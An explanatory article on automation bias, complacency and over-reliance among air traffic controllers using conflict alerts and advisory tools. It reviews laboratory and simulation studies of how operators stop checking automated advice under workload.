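# Automation bias and over-reliance on advisory tools in busy air traffic control

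## What controllers do, what advisory tools do, and what counts as over-reliance

Automation bias means using a tool's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It matters in air traffic control because controllers increasingly work with software that predicts which aircraft will come too close to each other or suggests what to do about it. The software is usually right, and a controller handling many aircraft has good reason to use it and little time to check it, so the controller may not notice when an output is wrong or missing. Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on what the job demands, what the tool does and how often it fails.

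### The controller's task

En route controllers handle aircraft during cruise and the long climbs and descents before and after it. The United States has 22 en route centers, according to AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control*, and each divides its airspace into sectors by geography and altitude. Two people usually work a sector. The radar controller watches the radar display, talks to pilots and issues instructions. The radar associate plans ahead, manages flight data and agrees with neighboring sectors how aircraft will cross the boundary. Under *Team Position Responsibilities*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's standing order to controllers, both must ensure separation.

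Separation in most en route airspace means keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The FAA's *Radar Separation* allows 3 miles in some lower airspace with good radar coverage, and *Vertical Separation Minima*, a page from a controller training text, gives 2,000 feet as the usual vertical minimum above about 41,000 feet. A conflict is a predicted or actual loss of the required minimum.

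Two hypothetical airliners, A and B, are both at 35,000 feet and flying at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. A is flying north, 80 miles from the point where their tracks cross, and B is flying east, 84 miles from it. They are 116 miles apart, and nothing on the display looks urgent. If nobody intervenes, they will pass 2.8 miles apart in a little over ten minutes.

To predict a conflict between two aircraft, the controller has to project both flight paths and compare them, then do the same for every other pair in the sector. Fifteen aircraft make 105 pairs. The controller can rule out most of them at a glance by altitude, but some of those pairs could still conflict if an aircraft is climbing or descending. *Conflict Detection*, an explanatory article on en route control, describes detection as arguably the most complex part of the work. Resolving a conflict is fairly straightforward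 once the controller has found it. The controller tells a pilot to change level, heading or speed, and checks that the pilot complies.

Controllers also learn to leave a margin for their own lapses. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course at NATS, the British air traffic service, where trainees learn to arrange traffic so that it stays separated even if they issue no further instructions. A trainee who plans to "sort out" aircraft A and B later has therefore already made a mistake in technique, although the two are still more than a hundred miles apart.

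The case for giving controllers software rests on known human weaknesses. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists four: people are poor at noticing rare and unexpected events, they tend to see what they expect to see, they have trouble projecting complicated flight paths through space and time, and they have trouble holding information in working memory. Software can do much of the projecting. But someone then has to notice when the software fails, and failures of good software are the kind of rare and unexpected event that people are poor at noticing.

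### Four kinds of tool

**Last-minute conflict alerts** watch the radar tracks and warn when two aircraft are about to lose separation or have already lost it. In Europe this system is called Short Term Conflict Alert, and it warns the controller handling the aircraft. Guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air navigation organisation, put the warning time at up to two minutes. A two-minute warning for A and B would come when they were 27 miles apart and closing at more than 11 miles a minute. In those two minutes the controller must notice the alert, choose an instruction and speak it, and the pilots must understand it and turn or climb, so the controller has time to look at the radar but little else.

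**Conflict detection aids** look further ahead, commonly up to about twenty minutes, and identify aircraft predicted to come too close, but don't recommend what to do. In the United States, the FAA provides the En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST) at the radar associate's position. It combines flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks to predict each aircraft's position. Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, which reproduces the FAA's glossary, lists red alerts for a predicted minimum separation of 5 miles or less and yellow for 5 to about 12. A and B would show red. The FAA's *Decision Support Tools* requires controllers to evaluate each alert and act as early as practical, subject to their other duties. They may test a change of route or level in the software, but may not substitute its predicted positions for radar positions. European plans give the radar controller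 similar help. The eATM Portal's *Enhanced ATC System Support to the Tactical Controller* describes a display of free and occupied levels and a way to test a "what-if" flight path for conflicts.

With A and B this far apart, the controller has minutes to check, but waiting means B has to slow down more. Slowing B by 20 knots ten minutes before the crossing widens the gap there to 5.3 miles. When A is three minutes from the crossing, the same gap requires slowing B by 60 knots, which a jet at that height could hardly do in time.

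**Resolution advisories** add a suggested instruction, such as slowing B by 20 knots or turning it behind A. Here the term means advice to the controller, though pilots also use it for commands from the collision avoidance system in the cockpit. The time a controller has to check the advice depends on how early the software finds the conflict and how long its solution stays valid as both aircraft move. These tools are the rarest in daily use. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the tools then in operation predicted flight paths and flagged possible conflicts but did not suggest an action. They thought ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype not yet in operation, came closest to automating the decision.

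**Traffic-flow planning tools** deal with the number of aircraft in an area and seldom with a particular pair. According to AVweb, flow controllers, who do not talk to pilots, compare the projected traffic in an area with set limits and delay departures or arrivals when it exceeds them. They might hold B on the ground for 15 minutes because the sector was going to be full, and the conflict with A would never arise. The FAA's SMART system is one of these planning tools. Planners often have between half an hour and several hours to question a forecast. A planning mistake leaves the sector controller with more traffic than expected.

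Some of these tools also change how much traffic a controller receives. EUROCONTROL treats the conflict alert as a safety net, which means its only purpose is safety and planners ignore it when they calculate how many aircraft a sector can take. Decision support tools, by contrast, are meant partly to help controllers handle more traffic. If a service provider has raised a sector's capacity because of a detection aid, it is already counting on controllers to rely on that aid. A controller who went back to checking every pair of aircraft by hand might not keep up.

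### Where the software stops and the decision begins

Automation can help at four stages of handling the conflict between A and B. Software can gather information by collecting radar positions and flight plans. It can analyse that information by calculating that the pair will pass 2.8 miles apart. It can recommend an instruction, such as slowing B. And it can act by sending the instruction to the aircraft over a data link.

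The National Research Council treats gathering and analysis together and sets out a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At level 1 the computer offers no help. From levels 2 to 4 it narrows the options from a full set to a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. Above level 6 it acts first and either informs the human afterwards or informs no one. An advisory is any output that informs or recommends while the controller keeps the decision. It can go no higher than level 5, because above that level a controller who does nothing has in effect consented.

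A practical reason for keeping clearances below that line is that a pilot told to climb, for example, may be unable to comply or may carry out the instruction wrongly. Passing an aircraft to the next sector has more predictable results, so a computer can do it at little risk. The National Research Council recommends lower levels of automation where uncertainty and risk are higher.

Formally, the decision stays with the controller, who issues the instruction and has the duty to ensure separation. But if the controller approves every suggestion within a second of its appearance, the aircraft receive the same instructions as they would from a fully automatic system. The controller's contribution is to check the advisory against radar, flight data or their own projection before acting.

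### How reliance goes wrong

Even in ordinary operations, the software's information about A and B can differ from what the aircraft are doing. *ERAM*, an annotated copy of the FAA's rules for EDST, notes that the flight plan in the system may include clearances that controllers have not yet issued to the aircraft. Suppose the radar associate has entered a climb to 37,000 feet for B, but the radar controller has not yet passed it to the pilot. The radar still shows both aircraft level at 35,000 feet, but the detection aid calculates that B will be 2,000 feet above A at the crossing, so it gives no alert. If the controller misses the conflict because no alert appeared, that is an **omission error**.

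In the reverse case, the pilot of B has been told to climb and has started climbing, but nobody has updated the system. The software still predicts that both aircraft will be at 35,000 feet and recommends that A climb to 37,000 feet, although the radar shows B already climbing to that altitude. A controller who accepts this advice makes a **commission error**, which means acting on wrong advice when contrary information was available. If the radar had shown no sign of a problem, the advice would still have been wrong, but accepting it would not have been a commission error.

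Both errors can come from automation bias, in which the controller uses the tool's output in place of their own search. **Complacency** means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, so that the controller misses a failure or catches it late. A complacent controller might glance at A and B once, see no alert, and return to them with three minutes left. Automation bias and complacency overlap, and an observer can seldom tell which of them caused a missed conflict. **Over-reliance** means depending on a tool more than its reliability justifies, and it covers both.

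**Disuse** is the opposite failure. The aid correctly shows A and B in red, but the controller dismisses the alert because the last several were pointless. The controller may still find the conflict unaided, with extra work, or may find it late. According to the National Research Council, mistrust of a tool can lead to disuse and overtrust to complacency. The Council names the tool's reliability as a main influence on trust, although a controller's trust depends on how reliable he or she perceives the tool to be.

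**Taskload** is the demand placed on the controller, in this case by A and B, thirteen other aircraft, a line of storms and a full radio frequency. **Workload** is how hard the controller finds it to meet that demand, and researchers often measure it with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index. An experienced controller may handle the same fifteen aircraft with time to spare, while a newly qualified one may barely keep up.

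### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alert from a detection aid is a hit if there is a real conflict and a false alarm if there isn't. Failing to warn of a real conflict is a miss, and giving no alert is correct when there is no conflict. Designers set the alert threshold to balance misses against false alarms. They usually accept more false alarms to avoid misses, because a missed conflict can end in a collision.

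How many more depends on how rare real conflicts are, as a worked example from the National Research Council illustrates. A warning system catches 99.9% of hazardous events, raises a false alarm in 5.9% of harmless cases, and works where one case in a thousand is hazardous. In a million cases it would produce these results:

| | Real conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 999 hits | 58,941 false alarms |
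| No alert | 1 miss | 940,059 correct silences |

Only 999 of the 59,940 alerts are real, or about 1 in 60. (The council's figure is 1 in 59.) Yet the system's reliability, the share of all cases in which its output is correct, is 94%, and its silence is wrong less than once in 900,000 cases. A controller would be right to doubt any single alert but trust the system's silence almost completely. A single reliability percentage hides that difference, as does a single rating of how much a controller trusts the tool.

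These numbers are illustrative, and systems in service can do much better. Kearney, Li and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of alerting designs on air traffic controller's eye movement patterns*, cite a figure of 12% for false short-term conflict alerts in COOPANS, a system used in five European countries. Controllers also see nuisance alerts, which are correct by the software's rules but useless to someone who has already dealt with the problem. For example, aircraft A and B may set one off after the controller has told B to turn but before the turn shows on the radar.

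### When reliance is excessive

Checking an advisory is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the burden of checking. If *p* is the chance that the advisory is wrong and that a check would reveal it, *H* the harm from acting on it, and *c* the burden of the check, the controller should check when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. Even the severe harm of a collision does not mean a busy controller should check everything, because each check takes attention from other aircraft, among which there may also be a conflict.

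Suppose a tool gives 30 advisories an hour, one in a thousand is wrong, and each takes ten seconds to check. Checking them all takes five minutes an hour and finds about one error every 33 hours. A controller in a quiet sector can easily spare that time. In a busy sector, it may come out of the only time the controller has to scan for conflicts the tool missed, so it may be better to quickly check only the riskiest advisories. Agreeing with a tool is therefore not in itself a bias, and whether reliance is excessive depends on how reliable the tool is and how much checking takes away from other work.

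In some airspace, controllers are required to accept an advisory tool's results. Over the oceans, where much of the traffic is beyond radar range, the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014) instructs controllers that they "must assume that the conflict probe separation calculations are accurate". A conflict probe is an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. *Conflict Detection and Resolution*, a more recent copy of the rule, has the same wording. Controllers may override the probe only in listed situations, such as when they are applying a separation standard it does not support. They must also keep the flight data current, because the probe's results may otherwise be misleading. An oceanic controller who follows the probe without a second calculation is therefore doing the job as the FAA defines it, but is over-relying on the probe if they have let the flight data go out of date.

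Over-reliance is hard to measure by how often a controller agrees with a tool. If the tool is right 99 times in 100, a controller who carefully verifies every advisory and one who verifies none will agree with it almost equally often. They differ in what they look at before agreeing and in what they do when the tool is wrong.

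## How repeated use and high workload lead people to stop checking: theory and general laboratory evidence

Controllers can stop verifying advisories without deciding to. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the research on complacency and automation bias together in one model. They argued that both occur because people's attention drifts away from a system that keeps being right.

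### How correct advice wears checking down

In the first week with a tool that suggests how to resolve conflicts between two aircraft, a controller might check each suggestion against the radar, find it sound, and come to trust the tool more. But checking takes time that the controller could spend on a pilot's request or on an aircraft about to leave the sector, where attention makes a visible difference, so the controller's attention shifts to those tasks. The controller may then begin to glance at the radar without working out where the two aircraft will be in five minutes, and in a busy period may accept a suggestion without checking it at all.

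Because the tool is still right, the aircraft stay apart and the rest of the work goes better than before, so the controller sees no sign that a safeguard has gone. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop in which less checking has no bad result, so people check even less. They compare it to what other researchers call learned carelessness. The loop should be strongest with the best tools, because they make the fewest errors that could interrupt it.

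A second loop works in the opposite direction. When the controller notices that the tool has given wrong advice, trust drops and checking recovers. But if they accept wrong advice and the aircraft happen to pass safely anyway, the error looks like another success.

How far someone drifts into not checking a tool depends on the person, the tool and the situation, including the workload. A controller with a busy radio frequency and a line of storms has much more to attend to than someone watching a single system.

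If the model is right, people should miss more of an automated system's failures when they have other tasks to do. They should check less as correct advice accumulates, and check more once they have caught an error. Experiments support the prediction about accumulating correct advice less well than the other two.

### Missing failures while busy with something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch.

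The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it changed. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was.

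So the failures were visible enough, but people missed them when steering and fuel competed for their attention. The changing routine may have protected people by keeping them from settling into a fixed view of it. Thackray and Touchstone had already looked for a similar lapse in a simulated air traffic task, and Metzger and Parasuraman later tested working controllers.

A weakness of the 1993 design is that the routine failed repeatedly within half an hour, which no tool in service could do for long. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman therefore let the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. When people did a complex monitoring task along with other tasks, more of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. People who did only the complex task caught it equally well early and late.

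They also tested a simple monitoring task, and people again did worse late in the session. High workload is unlikely to explain that. Researchers have long known that people watching for rare events become less alert, especially when the task is dull. A controller on a quiet night shift may therefore miss a failure for a different reason than a controller in the afternoon rush.

In both experiments the automation failed by missing something. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick also tested what happens when it gives wrong instructions. In their 1999 study, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. The students with the computer made both omission and commission errors,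 and they did far worse than the other group on events where the computer gave no prompt or a wrong one.

Both groups could see the same instruments, and these were accurate. The aided students also had information from the computer, and they did worse than the others whenever that information was wrong or missing. The study couldn't establish whether they had failed to look at the instruments or had looked and believed the computer instead.

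### What people had looked at when they accepted wrong advice

Manzey and his colleagues designed their experiments to answer that question. In the first, they trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to diagnose it and order the right repair, while also recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and responding to a signal that appeared at random. The readings they needed stayed hidden until they clicked on them, so the researchers could see which ones each student had checked.

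Fourteen students worked without help, and the other 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault. For a third of the 42, the aid gave only the diagnosis. For another third it also listed what to do, and for the rest it carried out the whole repair once the student approved. The researchers warned all 42 that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and got the next one wrong.

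When the aid was right, aided students diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group, and reported less workload. Those whose aid did the repairs at once became better at remembering to record the carbon dioxide levels, as one would expect if their attention had moved to other tasks. But when the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students accepted its diagnosis, whereas only one of the 14 unaided students got that fault wrong.

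Over the session, the aided students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they still opened about 93% of the essential ones. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the students kept checking but no longer took in what they saw.

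In the life-support experiment, how much the aid did made no clear difference to how many people accepted its wrong diagnosis. Between 36% and 50% of each group accepted it, and with 14 people in a group that spread could easily be chance. Earlier studies had suggested a difference. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarize, pilots had to deal with ice forming on the wings or the tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the one that recommended an action. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2007 with military command decisions. These two studies suggest that wrong resolution advisories would mislead controllers more than wrong conflict alerts do, but the life-support experiment does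 not confirm this.

The click records are also relevant to a dispute over the word "complacency". In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* that it is a folk label mistaken for an explanation. People say an operator missed a failure because of complacency, then cite the missed failure as evidence of the complacency, so the claim can't be disproved. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that investigators apply such labels to accidents that have little in common with the original experiments.

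Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending trust in automation and related ideas by arguing that researchers can measure them through behavior, physiology and questionnaires, separately from performance. In the life-support experiment, for example, Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis, then counted how many the student opened. The definition isn't circular, because a student could check too little without suffering any harm, or check everything and still make the error.

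Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of how people use the word is still fair. An investigator who knew only that 18 students had accepted a wrong diagnosis, and concluded that they had not bothered to check, would have been wrong about 11 of them. The criticism also applies in part to the 1993 study, which measured how many failures people caught but not where they looked. That study shows that steady reliability made people miss more failures, but it can't show what each person was doing at the time.

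### What a first failure changes

Manzey and colleagues then tested how the habit develops. They gave 88 students the aid that carried out repairs on approval. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session after five correct ones, and the other half received one after twenty correct ones. In each half, 22 students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end.

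| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Far fewer students accepted the wrong diagnosis after an early failure (2 of 44) than without one (9 of 44). The model predicts that students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses would be more likely to accept the wrong one than those who had seen five, but they were not. Checking of the essential readings also did not decline measurably over the longer sessions.

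The experiment may have missed an effect of longer use. Only 11 students made the error, too few to reveal a modest effect, and the longer session lasted just two hours. Controllers use a tool for years, which Manzey and colleagues themselves warn a laboratory can't reproduce. Alternatively, most of the decline in checking may happen early. After a few correct answers, or even after training in which the aid is always right, people may already check as little as they ever will.

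Students who met an early failure also reported much less trust in the aid, and it took about twenty correct diagnoses for their trust to recover. Their checking did not decline as trust returned: they opened 97% of the essential readings throughout, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. Trust ratings alone would not have revealed this difference in checking.

When a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Another four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the flow on the screen was much lower. Only one student did what "bias" might suggest, following the aid despite knowing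 that the readings contradicted it, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

### Trusting silence and obeying alerts

The life-support aid always gave a diagnosis, but a conflict detection aid gives no alert for most aircraft. A controller can trust that no alert means no conflict without trusting the alerts the aid does give. The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished **compliance**, which is acting on an alert, from **reliance**, which in this narrower sense is assuming that all is well when there is no alert.

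If an aid raises many false alarms, people respond to its alerts more slowly or ignore them, which is called the "cry-wolf" effect. If it misses conflicts and people find out, they stop relying on its silence and go back to searching for conflicts themselves. Too much compliance with alerts leads to commission errors, and too much reliance on silence leads to omission errors.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested two alert thresholds on student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while a small display in the corner of the screen showed nearby traffic. An alert warned them of aircraft predicted to pass within three miles. In one experiment the basic alert had 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. In another it had 4 misses and 16 false alarms,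 so both versions were right 75% of the time.

With more false alarms, the pilots complied less, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe had expected that a slower response might help, because the paths of two aircraft are easier to judge as they come closer. They concluded that some extra false alarms are worth accepting to avoid misses. That advice suits their task better than a controller's, because about half the encounters in the experiment were real conflicts. Most alerts were therefore correct even in the version with more false alarms, which would be much harder to achieve where real conflicts are rare.

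A controller can therefore rely on an aid too little and too much on the same shift, dismissing its alerts as nonsense while no longer scanning the aircraft it has not flagged. The second habit is harder to break because checking for missed conflicts takes much more work than checking an alert. An alert involves only two aircraft, but to find a conflict the aid missed, the controller would have to go back to comparing every pair in the sector.

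### When there isn't time to check everything

Suppose a tool gives a controller 40 advisories an hour and each takes 30 seconds to verify. Verifying them all would take 20 minutes of every hour. If traffic leaves the controller only 10 minutes free, half the advisories go unchecked. If 1 in 200 advisories is wrong, a wrong one goes unchecked about every ten hours.

Heavier traffic makes this worse because it brings more advisories and leaves less time to check them. If 50 advisories arrive in an hour and the controller has five free minutes, the controller can verify 10 and must leave 40 unchecked, so a wrong one gets through about every five hours.

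The controller could instead check all of the original 40 advisories for 15 seconds each. If the shorter check still catches four errors out of five, one wrong advisory gets through about every 25 hours rather than every ten. But if the controller rushes, looks at the advisories without taking them in, and catches only half the errors, the rate returns to one every ten hours, even though every advisory was checked.

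It seems unfair to call this controller complacent. Nobody can do 20 minutes of checking in 10 minutes, and the other aircraft need attention too. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued similarly in 2000 that researchers should judge monitoring against the best possible division of attention, and pointed out that even someone who divides it perfectly will miss some failures. Calling the controller complacent would be even less fair if the tool were more accurate. If only 1 advisory in 2,000 were wrong, a controller who checked none of the 40 advisories an hour would accept one wrong advisory every 50 hours on average, fewer than a controller who checked half of the original tool's advisories.

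Some of the laboratory evidence agrees with them. The life-support students mostly stopped opening readings they could do without, which was a sensible economy.

But people also cut back on checking in ways that are hard to defend as good use of their time. In the 1993 experiment, some of the participants with constant reliability had a routine that was poor from start to finish, which gave them the most reason to keep watching. Yet the constant-reliability participants as a whole caught far fewer failures than those whose routine was poor only half the time. Wickens and Colcombe cite studies in which people kept depending on aids that were less than about 75% reliable, although they would have done better to ignore them. The students who opened every reading without taking it in spent most of the time that checking takes but got no protection from it.

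To decide how much to check, a controller also needs to know how often the tool is wrong, and checking is the main way to find out. A controller who verifies 20 advisories an hour will find an error about once every ten hours, and would need many shifts to be sure that a software update had doubled the error rate. A controller who has stopped verifying might not find out until an aircraft was in the wrong place. Checking less can be rational, but a controller who checks less has no easy way to know whether they are checking too little.

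### Time pressure, expertise and effort

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that it did, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that it made people rely on automation less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and reports a further experiment with 28 pathology staff, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience.

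The participants looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumor cells. Two weeks later they did it again with estimates from a real AI system, which was accurate on about half the images and badly off on many of the others. In each round, half the images had a ten-second limit and the rest had none. The researchers counted a case as automation bias when someone who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

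This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change the number of cases, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people often give slightly different estimates on different days and no group did the task twice without help.

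There is firmer evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each person moved toward the AI's answer, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Someone who first estimated 30%, saw the AI's estimate of 50% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Under time pressure, the participants' average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI, so relying on it probably helped them on most images and hurt them more on the ones it got badly wrong.

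A countdown also doesn't reproduce the conditions of a busy sector well, and the researchers acknowledge the same limitation for busy pathology departments. It limits the time for one task but gives people nothing else to do. In the 1990s experiments, the pressure came from other tasks that kept needing attention, and the evidence that people missed more failures is stronger there. Controllers face both kinds of pressure because they have limited time to resolve a conflict and must manage the rest of the traffic meanwhile.

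Professionals may do better than the students who took part in most of these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend and had an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Experts have both more knowledge and more motivation, so the comparison can't show which of the two protects them. The pathology staff with more experience also moved less toward the AI's answer, while those who felt more confident when using the AI moved further toward it.

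The effort of checking has a more consistent effect than time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took more work. The life-support students behaved similarly. When two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, they opened nearly 98% of the readings they needed. When they also had to intervene in the system to see how it responded, they completed 91% of the steps, and the students whose aid did the most for them skipped that test most often. A controller can verify a small speed reduction fairly quickly, but must project a climb through several occupied levels against every aircraft nearby. If controllers respond to effort as these people did, they are more likely to accept the climb without checking it.

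## Simulations with conflict detection aids: what happens when the tool misses a conflict

When a conflict detection aid misses a conflict, the controller has no advice to check. The two aircraft look like any other pair on the display, so only a controller who is still searching for conflicts will find them. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether people keep searching when they have an aid, first with students and later with working controllers.

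### Two missed conflicts in two hours

The FAA's medical institute ran an early test while the agency was planning to automate much of en route control. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) sat 40 paid university students with no air traffic training at a console built to look like a radar display. For two hours the students watched 16 aircraft, eight on each of two flight paths that did not cross, while recorded noise from real radar rooms played.

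The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, work out whether they were heading toward each other, and if so give one a new altitude. They also watched for a simpler fault, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. Half the students had an aid that announced same-altitude pairs in a corner of the display, and the other half compared the altitudes themselves. During the session, 24 such pairs appeared, and 12 were real conflicts. The aid announced 22 of the pairs but missed two conflicts, one in the first half hour and one near the end. Each missed conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds.

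All 40 students caught the early conflict. Five of the 20 aided students and four of the 20 unaided students missed the late one. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to miss these two conflicts more often than the unaided students, especially the late one.

The aid did slow some students down. They took an average of 28 seconds to find the early conflict, compared with 14 seconds for those working without it. Two airliners flying toward each other, each at 480 knots, would get nearly four miles closer in the extra 14 seconds. By the end of the session the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students slowed down over two hours of comparing altitudes. Their average across all the same-altitude pairs rose from about 20 seconds in the first hour to 30 in the second.

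Thackray and Touchstone explained why the aid did so little harm by pointing to their instructions. They had told the aided students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that catching these was an important part of the job, and in their experience students took such tasks seriously. The two groups also gave similar ratings of effort and attentiveness.

Another likely reason is that the students had nothing else to do. In the 1993 flight simulation, people missed many failures only when they had other tasks. Thackray and Touchstone's students had no pilots to talk to or neighboring sectors to deal with. Something happened on the display about every 200 seconds, and when the aid announced a pair, they found it and responded in less than seven seconds. They could use the time the aid saved only to watch the same 16 aircraft, while a controller would have used it for other work.

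The experiment was also too small to rule out a serious effect. Each group had 20 students, and each student faced one late failure, so the difference between 15 detections and 16 is compatible with an aid that lowers detection by 30 percentage points or raises it by 20. Thackray and Touchstone thought a firm answer might require long field studies, with rare errors introduced under real or very realistic conditions.

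### Working controllers

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested professional controllers to study "free flight", a plan under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart, while controllers watched and stepped in when necessary. Their experiment, published in 2001, compared controllers who directed traffic with controllers who only monitored it. In heavy traffic, those who only monitored were worse at detecting conflicts.

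No aid failed or misled anyone in that experiment. One plausible explanation is that a controller who has just turned an aircraft knows where it is going and why, while one who only watches has to work this out from the display. This matters for aids because a tool that takes over the search for conflicts moves the controller partway from doing the work to supervising it.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers a conflict detection aid in simulated free flight. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

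According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, eye tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often with the aid than when working by hand. Many of the students in the life-support experiment, by contrast, opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

This is the best evidence that having an aid can cause professionals to overlook a conflict that the aid misses, but it rests on a single conflict. The controllers faced the same conflict with and without the aid, so the difference can't be explained simply by the conflict being hard to see. But its geometry or timing may have made the difference larger or smaller than it would be for other conflicts. Thackray and Touchstone had guarded against this by having the aid miss one pair of conflicts for half of their aided students and a different pair for the rest.

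In service, the same tool can produce both the benefit seen in the first experiment and the loss seen in the second. Suppose a controller catches 97% of conflicts by hand. With an aid, the same controller catches 99.9% of the conflicts the aid flags but only 60% of those it misses. Out of 1,000 conflicts, the controller would overlook 30 by hand. With an aid that misses 1% of conflicts, the controller would overlook about 5, including 4 of the 10 the aid missed. With an aid that misses 10%, the controller would overlook about 41, more than by hand. The aid stops being a net benefit when it misses more than about 7% of conflicts.

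These figures are invented, but they show why a service provider can't decide whether to install an aid from an experiment on its failures alone. A good aid can make controllers much worse at finding the conflicts it misses and still prevent far more errors than it causes. The remaining errors are also different, since most now occur where the software failed too.

Where the aid shows its alerts also affects how much a busy controller relies on it. *Separation Management*, an FAA technical note (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), points out that a controller working a sector alone, particularly under high workload, would probably look very little or not at all at the radar associate's display, the only place the alerts appeared at the time. In that case, heavy traffic leads to disuse of the aid, and over-reliance hardly arises. Moving the alerts onto the radar display, as the FAA was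 then considering, gives controllers more help at busy times and also more opportunity to depend on the aid.

### Aids that miss conflicts and aids that raise false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots coped better with extra false alarms than with extra misses. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested whether the same is true of controllers. In their simulation, controllers were not responsible for some aircraft, which maneuvered freely, but had to separate the rest.

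With a reliable aid, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did without it. With an imperfect aid, their performance on this main task fell significantly. They did somewhat worse with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, but Rovira and Parasuraman describe this only as a marginal trend. The trend is in the same direction as the pilots' results, but it is weak evidence for setting an alert threshold in a working center.

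Controllers with the imperfect aid were more confident that they could manage without automation than those with the reliable aid, though trust ratings did not differ between the groups. This confidence may be useful when an aid starts to fail, provided it leads controllers to search more, but a confident controller could still be looking at the wrong aircraft.

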